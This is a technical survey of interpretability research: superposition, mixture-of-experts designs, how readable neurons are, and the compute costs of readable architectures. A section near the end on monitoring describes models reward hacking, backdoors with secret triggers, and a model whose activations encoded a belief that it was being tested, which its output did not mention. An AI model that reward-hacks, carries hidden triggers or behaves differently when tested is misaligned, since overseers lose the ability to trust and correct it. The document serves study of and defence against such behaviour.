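Zeros scattered through a weight matrix save little time on current chips. A mixture of experts instead skips whole blocks of weights, which the same chips handle well, so it can have more neurons with little extra computation per token. Many large language models already use this design to save compute. If the extra neurons also reduced the need for features to share neurons, a network could become both more readable and more efficient.

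### Routing, and what a larger pool could change

A mixture of experts replaces one feedforward layer with several smaller ones, called experts. A router multiplies the residual-stream vector x by a matrix to get a score for each expert, and only the experts with the highest scores run. The layer's output is

Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is a weight that the router computes from the scores. If 8 of 64 experts run, the layer needs memory for all 64 but does only an eighth of the computation.

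Yang and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to one very wide layer in which every neuron in an unchosen expert is zero. So it resembles the wide, sparse layers that Korznikov and colleagues found more readable. Unlike in those layers, the zeros come in blocks, and all the neurons in a chosen expert can be active together.

In a dense layer, a neuron reserved for a rare feature takes as much computation as any other, although it is almost always inactive. Sharing the neuron between several rare features puts that computation to use. Routing skips most of the computation for inactive neurons, which removes one reason to share them, but they still take up memory.

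Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, consider the extreme case of this idea. If at most k features are active on any input and each expert has at least k dimensions, then no features need to overlap when every possible set of k features has its own expert. For 10,000 features with 20 active, this would take about 4 × 10⁶¹ experts. Real models must send many combinations of features to the same expert, so some pressure to overlap remains.

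### Superposition in a toy mixture

To measure that pressure, Chaudhari and colleagues added experts to the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues. Each expert is an autoencoder of that kind with its own m dimensions. They compared a dense model that had 100 features and 20 dimensions with three mixtures that divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts and used 1, 2 or 5 of them at a time. Their measure of features per dimension is

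(1/n) Σ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m, summed over all experts,

where n is the number of experts in use at once and pₑ is how often the router uses expert e. The sum of an expert's squared weights, ‖Wᵉ‖², roughly counts its features, because a fully represented feature has a direction of length about 1.

The dense model had the most features per dimension, and this number fell as the number of experts rose. Part of the fall may come from the formula. The paper describes pₑ both as the probability that the router uses an expert and as the expert's average weight in the output. The probabilities add up to n, but the weights add up to 1. If the researchers used the weights, dividing by n makes the result for the 20-expert model five times smaller, regardless of its features. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the dense model and the 4-expert mixture, because n is 1 for both.

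The mixtures also had losses about 0.03 to 0.08 higher than the dense model's at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. In a smaller example with 6 dimensions, the dense model represented 10 features and the mixture represented 8. Some of the reduction in superposition therefore came from representing fewer features.

Those comparisons hold memory fixed, so a mixture does less computation per input than the dense model. When Chaudhari and colleagues held computation fixed and added experts of the same size, the average loss fell and most experts had less overlap. In one of their examples, with two features and three one-dimensional experts, a network that sent every input to the same expert had a loss of 0.08. Another network used one expert when only the first feature was active, another when only the second was, and the third when both were. Its loss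 was 0.025, because the choice of expert carried information that a single dimension couldn't hold.

Even in these toy models, many experts remained hard to interpret. Of 1,000 experts from 100 larger mixtures, 461 had no feature free of overlap. When all features were equally important, the experts represented all of them in superposition.

### Experts with a single neuron

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks each expert to one neuron and removes its activation function. For an input vector z, the layer computes

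Σ gᵢ (uᵢ · z) vᵢ, summed over the 8 neurons with the highest scores,

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and gᵢ is its score.

Scoring every neuron separately would cancel much of the saving, so the layer uses a search called product top-k. It arranges the neurons in a square grid and computes one score for each row and one for each column. A neuron's score is the sum of its row and column scores. The best 8 neurons must lie in the best 8 rows and the best 8 columns, so the search compares only 64 sums. The number of row and column scores grows with the square root of the number of neurons.

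Each layer has 16 such grids, which Schug calls channels. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, each grid measures 76 by 76, so 152 scores are enough to choose among 5,776 neurons. Across all the channels, 128 of the layer's 92,416 neurons (0.14 percent) are active for each token.

The layer is still nonlinear without an activation function. The score gᵢ depends on z too, so each neuron multiplies two readings of the input, and the choice of neurons changes from one input to the next. Schug tested whether an activation function would help, and also tried the router from PEER, an earlier design with single-neuron experts:

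| Version of the 1.2-billion-parameter model | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Schug's layer | 18.19 |
| With PEER's router | 18.30 |
| With Swish activation | 20.64 |
| With GeLU activation | 20.84 |
| With ReLU activation | 21.09 |

Adding even the best of these activation functions raised the loss by 0.13.

In the main comparison, Schug tested the new layer against two kinds of dense layer, a mixture that used 2 of 16 large experts, and PEER. Schug trained language models of several sizes on general text at each of four compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and compared the best model of each kind at each budget. The mixtures did better than the dense layers, and Schug reports that the new layer improved perplexity across the budgets.

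This is far better than the 100 to 1,000 times more computation that Gao and colleagues needed for sparse weights. But the compute budgets are small enough that an H100 running at its full dense speed would get through the largest in under two hours. Schug also notes that equal numbers of operations don't mean equal training time on current chips. Memory is another drawback. With a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, a million single-neuron experts take about 4.3 billion parameters per layer.

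### What the readability study measured

Schug studied readability in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories by comparing what Schug calls feedforward circuits. Each circuit consists of all the active neurons and their scores at one position in the text. Similar words tended to use similar circuits. In the third layer, the circuits closest to the one for "dog" included those for other animals, and the circuit for the name "Max" was close to those for other names. But the circuits closest to the one for "wore" were for words with no apparent connection to it in meaning.

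Schug tested whether the circuits affect predictions, using prompts such as "The turtle was", which the model should complete with "slow". Replacing the neuron scores with those from a prompt about a different noun moved the prediction towards that noun's adjective. The effect was moderate, and larger at the noun than at the last word before the prediction.

These experiments don't measure superposition or show that individual neurons each have one meaning. Names would probably also be near other names in an ordinary model's activations, and Schug didn't compare the two models. Encouragingly, 97 to 99 percent of the neurons in each layer were active at least once in 128 stories, so the model left little of its pool unused.

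### Designs meant to have readable experts

Yang and colleagues designed a mixture-of-experts model called MoE-X to make the activations inside each expert sparser. Its experts use ReLU, and its router favours the experts with the fewest estimated active neurons. The router computes this estimate from the average and spread of each expert's weights, without running the expert. In chess models with 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, ReLU cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

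They compared MoE-X with other designs that had the same number of parameters in use per token. Coverage is the best-detector score from their chess tests of activation functions, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board:

| Chess model | Coverage | Reconstruction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, with GeLU | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.212 |
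| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 | 0.211 |
| Monet | 0.312 | 0.528 | 0.210 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 | 0.214 |

Ordinary routing accounts for nearly all the gain in coverage, though the mixtures also had four times as many neurons to pick the best detector from. Most of the further gain in reconstruction came from ReLU. MoE-X also had the advantage of starting from the weights of a trained dense model.

On general text, the small MoE-X model had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for a dense model and 18.4 for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. MoE-X used about 45 percent more parameters per token than the dense model, so its lower perplexity doesn't show an advantage at equal compute. MoE-X's neurons were about as easy to describe as the directions of a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model.

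Monet and PEER scored below the dense model on both measures of readability, although Monet was designed to make experts monosemantic. In *Monet* (2025), Park, Ahn and colleagues built 262,144 experts per layer by combining parts. In one version, each expert pairs one of 512 sets of incoming weights with one of 512 sets of outgoing weights. This saves memory, but experts that share incoming weights also share neurons, so the layer has far fewer independent units than experts. Another version, which splits each expert differently, averaged 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points below dense models of similar size on eight language tests.

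The strongest evidence for Monet comes from deleting experts. When Park and colleagues removed the experts that a code model used mainly for Python, its success rate on Python problems fell by 30.6 points, while its average for five other languages fell by 1.1. Removing the JavaScript experts had a weaker effect, lowering the success rate by 9.1 points for JavaScript and by an average of 1.4 for the other languages. Experts can therefore separate broad subjects, which is useful for removing an ability, but an expert used only for Python may still do several unrelated things. Some of the published examples also look mixed. Park and colleagues label one expert "Bay Areas", but seven of its ten strongest activations are on "Water" in phrases such as "San Diego County Water Authority".

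Yang and colleagues suspect that the grid-like selection in Monet and PEER keeps experts from working independently. The arithmetic of product top-k supports this. Suppose an input needs the neuron in row 1, column 1 and an unrelated neuron in row 2, column 2. The scores of the neurons at the other two corners of that square add up to the same total as the scores of the two needed neurons. At least one of the other two therefore scores as high as the weaker needed neuron, and the search will normally select it too. Its incoming weights can still keep its output near zero, but the model has to learn such weights during training. Schug, whose layer uses the same kind of search, found that neurons in the same row or column tend to be active together.

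### Whether experts in existing models have one meaning

Studies of large mixtures not designed for readability disagree about their experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) found that neurons in such models are easier to read than those in dense ones. It also used a language model to label hundreds of experts in OLMoE, ERNIE and Qwen3. The model based each label on the 20 passages where the expert added the largest vector to the residual stream. A second language model then used the label to separate passages that activated the expert from passages that activated other experts. Most labels scored above 0.8 out of 1. One label described an expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

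A causal test of 30 experts in OLMoE, which uses 8 of its 64 experts per token, is less convincing. On prompts written to match an expert's label, the expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word, but this shows little more than that the expert was active. On prompts written for other experts, the router left it out 80 percent of the time, which is less than the 87.5 percent expected by chance.

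For each expert, *RouterInterp* (2026) takes the 20 sparse-autoencoder directions that best predict when the router will choose that expert, and groups them by meaning. The directions fall into many separate groups, though they are more alike than random ones. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) gives a reason to expect such mixtures. Because the router is a linear map, tokens with similar residual-stream vectors must go to similar experts, whether or not a person would group those tokens together.

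Both sets of results can be right. The labels describe an expert's strongest contributions, but an OLMoE expert processes one token in eight on average, far too many for its only job to be something as narrow as closing brackets. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that some neurons specialise in one domain even though their expert serves several. The locations of these neurons correlate only moderately with where the router sends text from that domain.

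A sequence of experts may be easier to interpret than a single one. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) grouped about 10 million tokens by path, the sequence of top-scoring experts across nine successive layers of GPT-OSS-20B. One group contained "overseas" and Chinese words with the same meaning. But with 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so tokens that share one should be very similar. A path also only labels a token and doesn't explain what any expert computes.

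### Where features still overlap

Experts all read from and write to the same residual stream, and adding more experts doesn't widen it. Schug's 1.2-billion-parameter model has a 640-dimensional stream and 92,416 neurons per layer. By the Welch bound, the incoming weight vectors of one layer's neurons must have a typical overlap of at least 0.04. Even if each neuron detected its own feature, those features would still interfere in the stream, and the interference weights between layers would remain. Each neuron also has 640 incoming and 640 outgoing weights, nearly all nonzero.

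The router works with even fewer dimensions. Schug's gating network first compresses the stream to 128 numbers, then uses them to choose neurons in all 16 channels. In an ordinary mixture, a router for 32 experts can read at most 32 directions. Ye and colleagues found that the part of the stream that one layer's router reads predicted that layer's top expert about 99 percent of the time, but the next layer's only about 35 percent of the time. Each router makes a coarse choice based on a small part of the stream, and that part changes from layer to layer. Anyone who wants to know why an expert ran has to separate the features that share that part.

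Combinations of experts can also represent features, just as two neurons that could be on together distinguished four features in the earlier cross-entropy example. A commenter on *Interpretable by Construction*, a blog post about a design based on PEER and Monet, warns of this. The post's author, who allows up to 12 active experts per layer, proposes checking whether experts are active together more often than chance predicts. That test would also flag pairs of experts that each represent a single feature, since features such as "Christmas" and "December" occur together in ordinary text. The author has not yet shown that individual experts in the design are monosemantic.

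Schug's design keeps attention dense. The attention heads still mix information from different positions through full matrices, so even understanding every feedforward neuron would explain only part of how the model makes a prediction.

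## How readable ordinary networks already are

The interventions so far are less useful if ordinary networks are already readable. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues scored neurons from a one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The same year, OpenAI's automated study of neurons found about 1.7 percent of them interpretable by its most generous measure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that results like these came mostly from weak tools and fixable faults in early networks. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI study and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

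### An image classifier, retrained

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Researchers could tell what many neurons in its early layers detected, but almost none in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that others had introduced to help deep layers learn. The retrained network had the same size and training data, but 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

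Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. Smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as one that responded to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds. With superposition, a small network's neurons should instead mix unrelated things.

The tools also improved between the two surveys, so the rise from almost none to almost all overstates the effect of the architecture. The main early tool generated an image that activated a neuron as strongly as possible. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese report on the essay, these images picked up stray whiskers and fur because the training set has so many cats and dogs. A newer version keeps the generated image close to the activations that real images produce, and it makes the original InceptionV1 easier to read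 too. But architecture must also matter, because Cammarata still gets messy deep layers when retraining the original design.

It is harder to say which architectural changes make a network's last layer readable. 高 gives ConvNeXt as an example of a modern architecture with a readable last layer. Unlike InceptionV1, ConvNeXt has residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, as in a transformer. It also has normalization layers, GeLU and a different kind of convolution, so comparing the two networks can't separate the effects of these changes. Residual connections are a plausible cause, because without them each layer has to use neurons to copy forward whatever later layers still need. That would fit Cammarata's description of the problem, that the later layers "overflow".

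These improvements made the network more readable without making it larger, a better trade-off than most of the interventions in earlier sections. But transformers can't gain much from these improvements because they already have residual connections and normalization. In the SoLU study, raters judged only about 35 percent of neurons in ordinary transformers readable.

In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested nine vision models in experiments with people and found that making a network bigger does not by itself make it more interpretable (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*).

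### Neurons that grow by association

Some neurons still respond to several things, and Cammarata attributes most of these cases to "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related patterns, and then patterns related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

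Recursive generalization predicts that the features sharing a neuron are related, in which case a reader can study the neuron directly. In superposition, features can share a neuron simply because they don't interfere. The combination is then close to arbitrary, and a reader needs a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features.

Cammarata reinterprets two classic examples along these lines. One is an InceptionV1 neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata reports that it detects V shapes, including the pointed faces of foxes and V-shaped jets of water, and that round shapes make its activation negative. The other is a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues presented in 2020 as an example of superposition. Those neurons appear to detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. Cammarata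 also found that no later neuron uses that combination to recover the car. This matters more than the new description of the neurons, because storing a car feature there would be useless if no later neuron used it.

Cammarata tried to force superposition by cutting one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and training it from scratch. The layer has no residual connection, so information could not bypass it. All ten neurons were readable, but each covered more than a neuron in the original layer. One combined the work of ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered many kinds of circle.

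This result is compatible with the toy models, in which features share dimensions only if they are rare enough. Curves are common in photographs, so a layer that detects rarer things, such as breeds of dog, would be a harder test. If a decoder could still recover the angle of a curve from all ten neurons together, the layer might represent more features than it has neurons, however clear each neuron looks on its own.

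*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) provides older evidence on the other side. Sparse autoencoders applied to the network's early layers revealed additional curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts. The extra curve detectors don't require superposition, because two neurons for neighbouring angles together can indicate an angle in between. The split neurons are harder to explain that way. According to 高, Cammarata found that autoencoder features respond several times more broadly than the original neurons, which would suggest that the autoencoder creates some of the mixing.

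Another difficulty is that a chain of associations can connect almost anything. 高 illustrates recursive generalization with a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers and ends up responding to broccoli, by way of yellow objects, round objects and dogs in flower fields. Researchers could check for this by asking raters to explain both real and random pairs of features, without telling them which are which. Following a neuron through training is better evidence than a plausible story, because it shows whether the neuron acquired each pattern from the one before.

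### An estimate for language models

Cammarata's best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Its neurons, like those of many recent models, multiply two readings of the residual-stream vector x:

a = SiLU(g · x) (u · x).

Here g and u are two lists of incoming weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate. When it is open, the activation a has the same sign as u · x, so a neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it. Cammarata counts these two cases, or poles, separately.

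By this count, roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. If every neuron used both poles, and each pole independently had a 90 percent chance of having one main job, both poles would meet that standard in only 81 percent of neurons.

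The figure also depends on how weak an activation the reader considers. One neuron activates strongly on text about the Titanic, while its weak activations include text about other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata regards these as related meanings, but a stricter reader might count several separate ones. The audit tool can also understate readability. It flagged some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated because it used only the preceding text and missed that the next word was "boat". In small samples Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when strongly active. Cammarata warns against treating any single score as precise, and says early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

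The 90 percent therefore can't serve as a baseline for the earlier experiments. The SoLU raters spent only a minute or two on each neuron. A more patient reader, or one who accepts related offshoots, would presumably find more readable neurons in both SoLU models and ordinary ones. Researchers would have to apply the new tools to both kinds of model to find out how much an intervention still adds to readability.

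### Testing strong activations

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed the essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They first tested whether the model depends on weak activations, which people usually ignore when interpreting neurons. On each token, they kept the strongest 7.8 percent of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9 percent.

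In the SoLU models, small activations that the raters never saw could carry features, and this test puts an upper limit on how much those activations contribute. For a model with a loss of 2, a rise of 2.9 percent is about 0.06, which is several times the typical difference in loss between SoLU models and ordinary ones, so the limit isn't negligible.

Tigges and colleagues then looked at what neurons do within circuits. For each neuron, they traced which earlier components drove its activation and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Two texts with nothing obvious in common can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that produced nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are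 genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description recovered 73 percent of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that such a simulation could restore.
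- Text that a model wrote from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, because random text is rarely about the neuron's subject. Even a vague description like "ships" would separate passages about the Titanic from most other text. The simulation is more demanding, because it has to predict activations token by token and preserve their effect on the model. But it covers only strong activations, where descriptions work best.

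### Circuits made of neurons

A year before the essay, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, had already found that circuits of neurons can be small. Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They measured this preference, m, as the difference between the scores of the two verbs, and defined a circuit's faithfulness as

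(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none).

The researchers measured m_circuit with everything outside the circuit held at its average activation, and m_none with every node held at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. The researchers also switched off only the circuit, to check that the preference disappeared.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Earlier studies found much larger neuron circuits, partly because many of them used the output of the feedforward layer, which is a vector in the residual stream, where single coordinates need not mean anything. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the layer, which made circuits about 100 times smaller. They then used a better method to estimate each neuron's effect, which closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

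The first of these reasons may also affect the comparison by Gao and colleagues, who found circuits about 16 times smaller in weight-sparse models. Their nodes included individual coordinates of the residual stream, which become meaningful when weights are sparse but not when they are dense. Some of the difference could come from describing the dense model in unsuitable units. Measuring how much would require repeating the comparison in units that suit each model.

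A circuit can be small even if its neurons each have more than one meaning. Choosing between two verbs is also a simple task, but Arora and colleagues studied a harder one too, in which the model names the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the answer by changing those neurons.

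*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares a model's strongest neuron activations with the features of a transcoder, a learned dictionary trained to imitate a layer. Many transcoder features matched single neurons in their inputs, their outputs and when they were active. The strongest neuron activations explained most of the model's computation and were about as interpretable as transcoder features. The remaining transcoder features changed from one training run to another, which makes it doubtful that they are parts of the model. But they represented many interpretable concepts that no single neuron did.

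### What a neuron writes

Most descriptions of a neuron cover the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, so it can respond to very different texts and still make the same contribution.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B raises the score of "John" for both a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). A network that learns to predict the next token has an obvious reason to group these contexts. Judged only by its inputs, though, the neuron looks polysemantic, and an automated description of when it is active doesn't mention the name.

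Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1 percent figure measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90 percent. It counts contributions in particular cases, so a neuron that adds one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another could still pass. Knowing what a neuron writes also doesn't explain why it was active, which someone looking for a hidden trigger needs to know. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests how useful neurons are for safety.

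### Larger models use more neurons

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixtures of experts, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to stay within a 2.9 percent rise in loss.

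| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In every dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose twentyfold. Even the largest model's share is nearly three times the 7.8 percent that Tigges and colleagues kept.

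Part of that difference comes from how they counted. Their model has a shared expert that runs on every token, and they kept all of it but left it out of the count. According to inneratom-ai, including it raises the share they kept to about 18 percent. If the shared expert's neurons are selected along with the others instead of all being kept, the model needs 12 percent.

The circuit of 200 neurons is much smaller because it only has to preserve a preference between two verbs, whereas the neurons in the table have to preserve nearly all of the model's predictions about a text. A person who wants to know why a model chose one word may have to read a few hundred neurons, but a full account of what the largest Gemma model does on a single token would require reading closer to 300,000, even if every one of them has a clear description.

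inneratom-ai also question how readable the neurons in experts really are. These neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two mixtures of experts, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent clarity in those models therefore came from the sorting of tokens. They have not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the router depends much less on which token it sees.

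Despite its title, the study tests only sparsity. It doesn't measure how many neurons have one main function, and inneratom-ai plan a separate labelling study to measure this.

### Unusual texts and unread combinations

Both the activations and their descriptions depend on the texts that researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability is supposed to help with situations that nobody anticipated. The post proposes testing the neuron descriptions on jailbreaks, random strings of words, system prompts, tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A high score on ordinary text doesn't show that an explanation passes this test, because the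 subject of an ordinary passage already reveals a lot about what the model will do.

Other researchers doubted how much the essay changes. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. His figure can be right even if 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, because someone can know what each neuron does without understanding what the neurons do together. Cammarata agrees that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

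A layer could have superposition even if each of its neurons had one clear meaning, because combinations of neurons could represent facts. A group of 1,000 neurons contains about 166 million sets of three, so a network could use such sets to represent far more facts than it has neurons. This would fit the finding that facts involve many neurons with related meanings. If a decoder could recover those facts from the layer, they would be in superposition by the definition of Prieto and colleagues.

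Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models close to full capacity compress features by overlapping them in the residual stream, but not in the neurons of feedforward layers. Linsefors reasons that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that overlap in both places would cause so much interference that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into separate components. It found fewer active components in the feedforward layers than there are neurons, while one would expect more if those layers used superposition. This evidence depends on the method finding every component.

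The size of current models makes overlap in the residual stream hard to avoid. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers of 21,504 neurons and a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions. If all the neurons in a layer have different jobs and their output vectors have equal length, the Welch bound implies a typical overlap of at least 0.012 between those vectors. The 286,000 neurons that the model needs per token average about 4,600 per layer. If these all contributed equally strongly and with random signs, projecting the layer's output onto one neuron's vector would pick up noise about 0.8 times as large as the signal. Real activations vary widely in strength, so the strongest would still be distinguishable from the noise.

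Clear descriptions of neurons do not remove this noise or the interference weights that connect unrelated features between layers. Making neurons clearer would therefore mostly improve the part of an ordinary transformer that is already most readable. A wider residual stream or sparser connections would address the noise and interference, but earlier experiments found that these changes have much larger drawbacks.

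## What overseers would gain for the price

Whether less interference is worth the drawbacks depends on what overseers want to do with a model's internals. They can watch for one known concept with a single clean direction, but arguing that a model contains nothing dangerous requires an account of the whole model.

### What each use requires

Overseers can monitor a concept they can name by collecting texts with and without it and training a linear probe to tell the two apart from the model's activations. The probe still works when other features overlap with one another, as long as they rarely push its reading past the threshold. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies this method to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and their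 probes are efficient enough to detect it in real time.

Interference matters more when the monitored concept is rare. In the running example, 10,000 features have random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and 20 are active on each input. The noise pushes the reading of an absent feature past the threshold on about one input in 2,500. If the concept appears on one input in 100,000, a monitor would raise about 40 false alarms for every real case. With 2,000 dimensions, the false alarm rate would fall to about one in 1.7 million inputs. Reducing overlap would therefore help a monitor for rare events a lot, but only if it reduced overlap with the direction the monitor reads.

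Finding hidden behaviour is harder, because nobody knows which direction to read. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (behaviours that a secret trigger sets off) in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations. A vector based on six general questions worked no better than random vectors. A vector based on the trigger worked better, but someone who suspects a backdoor doesn't know its trigger. Overseers in this position need a way to survey the model's features, though they don't need to read all of them.

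Some survey tools already work on dense models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

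Removing an ability requires finding every route by which the model can use it. Those routes may be a small part of the network, but missing one can leave the ability in place.

Readability throughout the model would matter most for arguing that nothing dangerous was missed. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of what the network computes with it. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, while claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour. But even a complete explanation of one feature gives no information about the features that nobody has found.

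### The costs on one scale

Experiments on readability report their costs as a smaller effective size, extra neurons or a higher loss. To compare them, one can ask how much extra training compute would make up for each. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, used this scale for sparse autoencoders and pointed out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows, roughly as

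L = E + aC⁻ᵇ,

where C is the training compute, a and b are constants, and E is the loss that no amount of compute removes. A rise from L₁ to L₂ then has the same effect as dividing the compute by

((L₂ − E) / (L₁ − E))^(1/b).

With E = 1.7 and b = 0.15, which are close to published values for the Chinchilla models, a rise of 0.1 in loss is equivalent to dividing training compute by 1.6 if the loss starts at 3, and by 6.8 if it starts at 2.

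| Change | Measured cost | Extra compute to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm | Matches ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times its size | About none |
| MoE-X instead of an ordinary mixture of experts | Perplexity of 19.4 instead of 18.4 | About 1.3 times |
| SoLU without LayerNorm | Matches ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Sparse attention in OLMo-7B | Loss of 2.29 instead of 2.25 | About 1.6 times |
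| TopK on whole layers | 24 layers do worse than 8 ordinary ones | More than 3 times |
| At most 8 active neurons per feedforward layer | 8 times as many neurons for the same loss | Up to 8 times |
| Sparse weights | Direct estimate by Gao and colleagues | 100 to 1,000 times |

All of these figures are rough. Those for MoE-X and sparse attention come from the formula, and those for SoLU assume the same amount of training text. In a reply to Bushnaq, Neel Nanda agreed with the general point but warned that the right curve for a given model is hard to find.

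None of the changes with smaller penalties makes a whole model readable. SoLU can leave features in weak activations, and sparse attention leaves the weights dense. Sparse weights limit connections throughout the model, but their penalty is far larger than any other in the table.

Reading a dense model with a sparse autoencoder doesn't affect the model people use, but the autoencoder misses part of the computation. Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually leaves the model predicting no better than one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Newer autoencoders may do better.

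### A hundredfold penalty in years

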